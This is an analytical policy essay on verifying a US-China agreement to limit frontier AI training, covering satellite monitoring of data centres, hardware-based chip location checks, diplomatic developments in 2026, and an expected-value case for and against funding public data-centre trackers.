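Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI before it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust one another.

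If outsiders know a site's capacity, they can calculate the largest training run it could complete in a given time. The table assumes that chips achieve 40 per cent of their theoretical speed and uses two invented limits of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. The first row describes a hypothetical site with chips as efficient as those at Abilene.

| Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10²⁶ | Days to reach 10²⁷ |
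|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical 50 MW site | 62,000 | 24 | 236 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 18 | 181 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,112,000 | 1.3 | 13 |

Because Horinger's capacity is uncertain, the 18-day estimate could be anywhere from about 10 to 41 days. Even 41 days is short compared with the life of a data centre. Satellite images can show that a country has too little computing power to break a limit, but not that a country with plenty is keeping to it. All three sites could break the lower limit within a month, and the smallest is at the bottom of the size range where the Federation expects satellite analysis to work. A 50 MW site with chips as inefficient as Horinger's would need about two months to reach the lower limit.

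A developer could also split a run between several companies or countries so that no single site exceeded the limit. Daley points out that better detection of buildings would not solve this problem, which requires adding up records and working out who is responsible. He also warns that the limit will become outdated. More efficient training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, and a model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer after training.

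Outsiders have been more optimistic about checks that governments agree to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, used deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions but still found that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They could check some agreements with existing hardware, but others would require a large investment in new equipment. This supports the case for an open deal with data centre access rather than for relying on satellites.

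A closed deal might work if the parties limited total computing capacity instead of individual training runs, because they could check compliance by counting buildings and chips. But this limit would also restrict medical research, online services and everything else that uses the same chips, so governments would give up far more than they would under a limit on training runs.

### Restricting what models may do

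Some proposals would limit a model's abilities or behaviour, for example by banning models that help people make biological weapons. The size of a data centre reveals almost nothing about whether a developer is complying with such limits. But outsiders can test a model once it is public, without the consent of the developer's government. This is easiest when the developer lets anyone download the model, as the Chinese makers of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 do.

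Public testing would miss models that a company or an army kept for itself, which may be the ones a rival fears most. It would also come too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. A government could promise to test models before release, but outsiders would need access to confirm that it had done so and that the tested model was the one in use.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that technical evidence could replace some of this trust. Systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Developers could then use cryptography to prove facts about the records to outsiders without revealing the model or its data. Independent evaluators could also repeat the safety tests. All of this would depend on the developer's cooperation, so it would be an open deal even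 if no foreign inspector entered the building. The proposal is notable for coming from China, but it is a scholar's argument, not a government offer.

### Could better analysis make agreement harder?

Daley argues that improvements in monitoring can reduce the room for an agreement. The records that show whether a laboratory declared its training runs may also show how often it experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. AI can infer these details by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements and supply-chain data. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better tools.

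A government that fears spying will share less information. Its rival then becomes less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement can use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Some invented numbers show how this could stop a deal. Suppose each side needs a detection probability of 0.72, as in the harder of the earlier bargaining examples, and its own satellites provide 0.5. Monthly records from data centres would raise this to 0.75, and both governments are willing to share them. Better AI then raises the figure to 0.8, but it also lets each side learn the other's military plans from the same records. The governments now agree to share only yearly totals, which provide 0.65 even with the better AI. That is below the 0.72 each side needs, so they can no longer make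 a deal.

Daley has no example of this happening with AI, and he assumes that the two governments have something to gain from an agreement. Parts of the argument have precedents in arms control, such as Iraq's resistance to inspections and the rising American standard of proof for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But no one has shown that the steps reinforce one another as he describes.

His argument appears to conflict with Vaynman's point that public images make access safer, but both may be right, about different kinds of information. Public images have already revealed the location and rough size of many data centres, so declaring these gives away little. Records of how a laboratory uses its chips are still secret, and they reveal more when a rival can combine them with public data. Outside monitoring could therefore make it easier to agree on declaring sites but harder to agree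 on declaring training runs.

To limit the problem, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else. He also wants the inspected side to be able to check what a system collected, kept and passed on. He admits that his idea is conjecture when applied to a state adversary, and that no safeguard can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists from both countries start testing systems together, in short cycles, before governments settle on negotiating positions.

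### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*.

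The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to share methods for testing models. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included this.

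None of these commitments limits data centres or requires governments to declare them, so satellite images cannot be used to check compliance. Even perfect images would not show whether a government had failed to report an incident or let a machine make a military decision.

Officials' stated reasons for talking do not help settle whether outside monitoring encourages or discourages negotiation. Bessent spoke of reducing shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings. The wording both governments published in September, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to the "risks and benefits" of AI and mentions neither verification nor public data. Inspections are not on the announced agenda, so officials have had no occasion to reject them by arguing that satellites are enough.

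Several groups outside government want the dialogue to cover verification. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use it to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

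Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that a flexible set of technical and political channels will emerge over at least one or two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. One obstacle is that many Chinese ministries and agencies have an interest in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. American experts may therefore have no obvious counterpart to compare estimates or settle definitions with.

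On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper on how the United States and China might verify AI commitments. They first turn broad goals into specific claims that someone could check, then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

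Data centre images would presumably help most with checking infrastructure. Chinese and American researchers could try this without waiting for a treaty. Each team could estimate the power and computing capacity of Horinger and Colossus 2 from the same commercial images, publish its reasoning and compare results with the other team. Huawei and the owner of Colossus 2 could then say how far off the estimates were. If either company refused, the researchers would still learn whether they could agree on what the images showed.

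## Should AI safety funders pay for open-source monitoring?

The United States and China can study each other's data centres with their own satellites, but almost everyone else depends on analysts who publish their findings. For AI sites, most of the funding for this work comes from AI safety funders, donors who want to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. They could spend the money on inspection methods or diplomacy instead. If the substitute hypothesis is right, public monitoring might even make a treaty less likely.

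### Who pays now

Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $2.74 million grant in March 2026 for a "Public Data Center Tracker". The money came from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October Coefficient gave Epoch AI another $22.7 million for general support, some of which may go to the tracker. Donations to Epoch AI with published amounts since 2022 total about $50 million, and about 96 per cent of that came from Coefficient.

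The tracker grant is small for its donor, Coefficient. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors in the field, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. The grant is less than 0.3 per cent of the 2026 estimate.

Fellowships also pay for some open-source monitoring. The 2025 Fall Fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, funded the Federation of American Scientists study of the data centres in Memphis and Ajman. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database through SPAR, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. A fellowship like this can produce a good study, but nobody is then responsible for checking the same buildings again a year later.

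Recent calls for proposals lean towards checks that need the monitored party's cooperation. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* sought designs for chips that can prove where they are or what they are doing. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026) won support on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, for research on proving how much computing a training run used without revealing anything else about it. *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), from the British government research agency ARIA, also covers verification, but between AI agents rather than states. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* was broader, covering both technical and international AI governance.

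| Work | Funder | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public tracker of AI data centres | Coefficient Giving | $2.74 million |
| Security features for AI chips | Longview Philanthropy | $2 million to $10 million for the whole call |
| AI governance projects of many kinds | Coefficient Giving | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant |
| Proofs about training compute | Donors on Manifund | About $8,000 a month for 4 to 12 months |
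| Verification between AI agents | ARIA | £100,000 to £3 million per project |

Coefficient closed its call in January 2026 and moved staff to finding important gaps themselves. It has not decided when to open another call. A new monitoring group may therefore have to persuade a few grantmakers that a gap exists before it can apply for funding.

### What does a grant add?

Intelligence agencies and the research firm SemiAnalysis already watch many of the same sites, but agencies keep most findings secret and SemiAnalysis sells its data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, does publish some unclassified studies with outside experts. NGA's *2025 Tearline Yearbook* contains nine of them, on subjects such as China's petrochemical industry and mining in Congo. However, the agency chooses its partners, and Beijing has little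 reason to treat it as neutral.

A grant therefore mainly pays for publication. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) lets anyone download and reuse its data for free if they credit the source. A Chinese university, a small country's foreign ministry or a sceptical senator can look up a site and dispute the estimate.

Some open-source monitoring would probably exist without AI safety money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* lists investors among the hub's intended users, and financial firms such as Bridgewater have paid Epoch AI for other work. Investors will keep paying for data centre counts, but they have no reason to want those counts to be free.

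Epoch AI launched the tracker four months before the March grant and had expanded it from 13 sites to 96 by early December. If the $2.74 million grant had paid for all 83 additions, each would have cost about $33,000. This figure is rough because general support also paid for the work and the grant may have to last for years.

In mid-September, the tracker had 86 sites and covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The next ten sites raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because companies kept building elsewhere. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a map left without updates for a year could be missing a site more than three times as large as anything on it. Funding a tracker therefore means paying for continued updates.

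Images account for part of that cost. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 96 sites would cost about $1.15 million a year, not including analysis.

Sales and ownership records may be a better use of funders' money. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses earlier Epoch AI figures for 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of them (15.7 million) to the company that owned them, but had by then found the buildings for only 15 per cent. Knowing who owns the chips does not locate them, but it lets investigators know whom to ask. The hardest chips to trace were 1.12 million attributed only to China and 3.36 million with small or unknown owners elsewhere.

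### A rough calculation

Suppose a deal is worth V, monitoring without a deal is worth M, and the chance of a deal is p. A grant for public monitoring raises that chance by a, because rivals have better facts, and lowers it by s, because of substitution. Without the grant, the expected value is pV. With the grant it is (p + a − s)V + (1 − p − a + s)M. The difference, before subtracting the cost, is:

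(a − s)V + (1 − p − a + s)M

Setting this to zero gives the largest substitution effect that the grant can tolerate:

s = a + (1 − p)M ÷ (V − M)

With invented values of V = 100, M = 5, p = 0.10 and a = 0.02, the grant breaks even when s is about 0.067. At that point, the chance of a deal has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent, so monitoring could cut the chance of a deal almost in half and still be worth having. If M is only 0.5, the grant breaks even when s is about 0.025, and the chance of a deal has fallen only to about 9.5 per cent.

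| Loss from substitution (s) | Chance of a deal with the grant | Net effect if M = 5 | Net effect if M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | +6.4 | +2.4 |
| 0.02 | 10% | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.05 | 7% | +1.7 | −2.5 |
| 0.10 | 2% | −3.1 | −7.5 |

The result depends heavily on M, which should include only what the grant adds. M might be 5 for the first public tracker but below 0.5 for a second tracker of the same buildings. Public data on AI sites can also be useful without any treaty. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images to officials planning electricity supplies and to residents who want to know whether a data centre is obeying its permit. A donor who cares only about catastrophes may give these benefits little weight.

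M can also be negative, because a public count could frighten a government into building faster or show an attacker what to hit. With M at −1, the grant breaks even when s is only 0.011. The grant would then have to improve the chance of a deal just to offset the harm it did otherwise.

Better facts do not always help either. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei's Horinger site had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre. An American official might conclude from this figure either that the United States can safely slow down or that it has no need to bargain. A Chinese official might refuse any limit that preserved such a gap.

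*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate geoengineering, is more optimistic. It concludes from earlier regimes, including those for radio frequencies and the ozone layer, that independent observation makes agreements more likely and more durable. But it also calls technical tools "necessary but not sufficient". Its precedents are drawn from successful cooperation, so they leave out cases where states had good measurements and still failed to cooperate.

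Nobody has measured s for AI. In the closest experiments, on companies' voluntary environmental programmes, people asked for less regulation mainly when nearly every company took part. Substitution should therefore be weaker if the public knows how much outsiders miss. It also can do little harm when a deal is already unlikely. If p is below 5 per cent and M is 5, even losing every chance of a deal would do less harm than the monitoring does good.

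That would change if talks became serious. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed the July statement asking Washington to help build tools for slowing AI development. Support from people who run the companies might raise p. There would also be more to lose from anything that gave governments an excuse to settle for less.

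Settling for less would not show up in s, because governments might still sign a deal but leave out the inspectors. Suppose the grant raises the chance of a deal to 12 per cent, with no loss from substitution, but makes the deal weaker. If M is 0.5, the gain disappears once the deal's value falls from 100 to just under 80. If M is 5, the value can fall to about 47. A funder should therefore consider how its grant would affect a deal's terms as well as its likelihood.

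The calculation leaves out what the money would have achieved elsewhere. Each unit of this opportunity cost lowers the break-even s by about 0.01.

### Four ways to spend the money

#### Public tracking of sites

Some evidence is easiest to collect now. A data centre's foundations can show how many rows of equipment it will hold, but only until the roof covers them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of an agreement. A good record from the years before would shorten that search. The eight proposals they compare focus less on finding hidden chips than on controlling chips whose location is known.

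The main objection to another tracking grant is that Coefficient has already paid for one. A new donor's money might only replace Coefficient's, or buy more frequent pictures of well-known American buildings. Funders have a better case for paying someone to find what Epoch AI misses, such as Chinese sites, rented capacity and buildings below 100 megawatts. That work would be slow and involve many false leads.

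#### Joint work with researchers in rival states

China is more likely to accept a data-centre count that Chinese researchers have repeated. The private seismic project of 1986 shows how quickly scientists can set up such work when both governments allow it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI development. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain from exchanging methods for testing AI. China has spent four years building a mandatory registration and testing system for models, and future advances in safety could come from either side. Joint estimates of data centres would be less sensitive than joint work on models, because each team could start from images that anyone can buy.

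The Chinese team could face far more risk than the American one. A scholar who maps China's computing for an American foundation may look like a spy at home, and might be unable to publish unwelcome results. Coefficient also warns that grants to organisations outside the American charity system need extra checks, and that foreign rules on accepting funds can delay these grants. A donor could avoid some of these problems by letting each team find its own funding and paying only for shared images and meetings.

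#### Inspection and hardware research

If an agreement limited training runs, governments would need evidence from inside data centres, which more satellite pictures would not provide. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes one scheme that would install special-purpose devices in data centres and analyse the sensitive records in a separate data centre, built for the purpose and checked by both sides. Neither the devices nor the separate data centre exists yet, and no government will sign an agreement that relies on untested equipment.

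Longview wants a working prototype that would locate a chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. In optical fibre, a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because that would require the signal to travel faster. Satellite images can't locate a particular chip, since they show only a building and analysts have to guess which chips are in it.

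Two companies have begun trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a system the company is building, which records the traffic to and from a rack of AI chips and recomputes some of the chips' work to check it. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its equipment, decide how to test it and publish the failures. Although Amodo would profit if governments bought such systems, it expects them to need support from intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

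China has reason to distrust this equipment. Longview says location checks could be used both to enforce American export controls and to verify a treaty with China, so a Chinese negotiator could fairly ask which purpose an American-designed chip served. Longview also concedes that fear of hidden backdoors could be a serious barrier, and that a state willing to break the rules openly could probably defeat the protections. The protections would work best against a state that wanted to cheat secretly.

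The research may also fail for more ordinary reasons. The applicant on Manifund thought the most likely cause of failure was that every secure proof would cost too much and every affordable one would be open to attack. At about $8,000 a month, finding that out would still cost less than buying monthly pictures of ten data centres for a year.

#### Direct support for negotiation

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods, such as inspectors who examine hardware and question staff, would already make unapproved training runs very hard to hide. If so, the main obstacle is political, and better images would not remove it. The history of the test ban supports this, because governments that disliked a limit could always find fault with the evidence. Donors could instead pay for unofficial meetings, the drafting of definitions, or training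 for officials. The Institute for Progress wants national AI institutes to build verification capacity together, and donors could fund preparatory work that the institutes' budgets don't cover.

In the calculation, if a equals s and M is 0.5, the tracker is worth 0.45. A negotiation grant that raised the chance of a deal by half a percentage point would be worth slightly more. If M is 5, the grant would have to raise the chance by 4.5 points to match the tracker.

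No donor could tell whether a workshop had achieved half a point, modest as that sounds. Presidents and ministers decide whether to negotiate, and a foundation-funded meeting seldom persuades them to. Scientists from both sides won Soviet support for sealed seismic stations in 1962, but the talks still failed. Funding negotiation also leaves less money for what the negotiators would need next. If the United States and China suddenly agreed to limit training runs, they would need tested devices more than another conference.

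A new donor should probably start by funding work to find Chinese and smaller sites and to have researchers in both countries estimate them, which would add more to what is already public than a larger general tracker would. Hardware research is a better use of the largest grants, since it takes years and most ambitious agreements would need it.

### The case for paying for none of it

A sceptic could accept all the praise for Epoch AI and still decline to fund public monitoring. The two governments that matter most can already see the large sites. Public estimates might help other countries follow a deal, but the deal doesn't need their signatures. The world's largest AI safety funder has also covered the work, at a cost that is very small relative to its budget.

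The capability may also become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. They cite an estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists, which is more cautious, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that analysts may miss even those if they don't know where to look. If small sites become dangerous, a method that a donor spent years developing to find large ones will be less useful.

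Public data also help people with other aims. Investors can use the tracker to choose stocks, officials to tighten export controls, and AI companies to judge how fast they need to build. Epoch AI does not lobby and says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. That neutrality makes its figures more credible, but a safety donor cannot control who benefits from them.

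Finally, a donor may never find out that it has done harm. If talks fail, nobody will be able to tell whether a public map made them seem less urgent. When M is small, a substitution effect of two or three percentage points would make the grant a mistake, and no survey or case study could detect one that small.

These objections are strongest against renewing a large general-purpose tracker out of habit, and weaker against a small grant that fills a known gap, which costs little and does little to convince anyone that outsiders can see everything. The argument about expiry could favour acting soon, while most of the computing is still in buildings that are easy to spot. But a donor who thinks a treaty is close and M is near zero would be right to spend the money elsewhere.

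### Conditions worth attaching

Coefficient already asks applicants to identify the main ways a project could fail or do harm. For monitoring grants, a funder could add contract terms that address the known risks.

The grantee should publish its methods and error ranges in enough detail for a hostile reader to repeat the work. Epoch AI explains how it estimates power from cooling equipment, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch does not describe in detail how to read the images. Marked-up pictures would show this. The grantee should also keep old estimates online after correcting them, because a rival will want to know how often the grantee has been wrong and in which direction.

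Coverage of the major powers should be as equal as the evidence allows. Analysts should search as hard in China as in the United States, though they cannot expect to cover the same number of sites in each, because permits and local news make American sites easier to study. They should also report separately how much of each country's computing they think they have found, since a single worldwide figure of 46 per cent could hide a large difference between the two.

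A treaty body should be able to take over the data without starting again. The test-ban network is a useful model. *From Particles to Policy* describes how national governments host its stations but run them to common standards, and how every signatory receives all the data. An AI tracker could give each site a permanent identifier, separate what analysts saw from what they inferred, and record power and chip numbers as well as H100-equivalents so that negotiators could choose the unit. The budget should cover the right to share the underlying images wherever the seller allows it.

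The grantee will also need rules for sensitive findings before it makes any. A map of a site's size and progress may be safe to publish, but a guide to the single cable that could shut it down is not. Someone other than the analyst who made a finding should decide what to withhold. Site owners should have a short, fixed period to point out errors or dangers, on the same terms for Huawei as for an American company. No government should see findings before they are published, because one private briefing could make the whole project seem like an arm of that country's intelligence services.

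Monitors should state beside each published estimate what open sources cannot verify. For a data centre, that would include which model is running, whether a training run is under way and how much computing might be hidden at similar sites. More people would read a sentence beside each figure than a page on methodology. Such a caveat is probably the cheapest way to keep monitoring from replacing inspections, since voters and officials are less likely to accept that substitution if the monitors say they cannot do the inspectors' job.

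Funding for monitoring should come with rules. Epoch AI discloses its donors and paying clients, insists on editorial independence, and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies. Disclosure helps, but an organisation whose estimates can move share prices should not own those shares. A second donor, preferably outside the United States, would make the monitoring less dependent on one American foundation.

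None of these terms can stop a minister from citing satellite pictures as a reason to keep inspectors out, but a funder can check whether this has happened when the grant comes up for renewal. The grantee could keep a public list of each time officials used its data, noting whether they were asking for more access or refusing it. If most were refusing it, the funder should move the money to inspection research.
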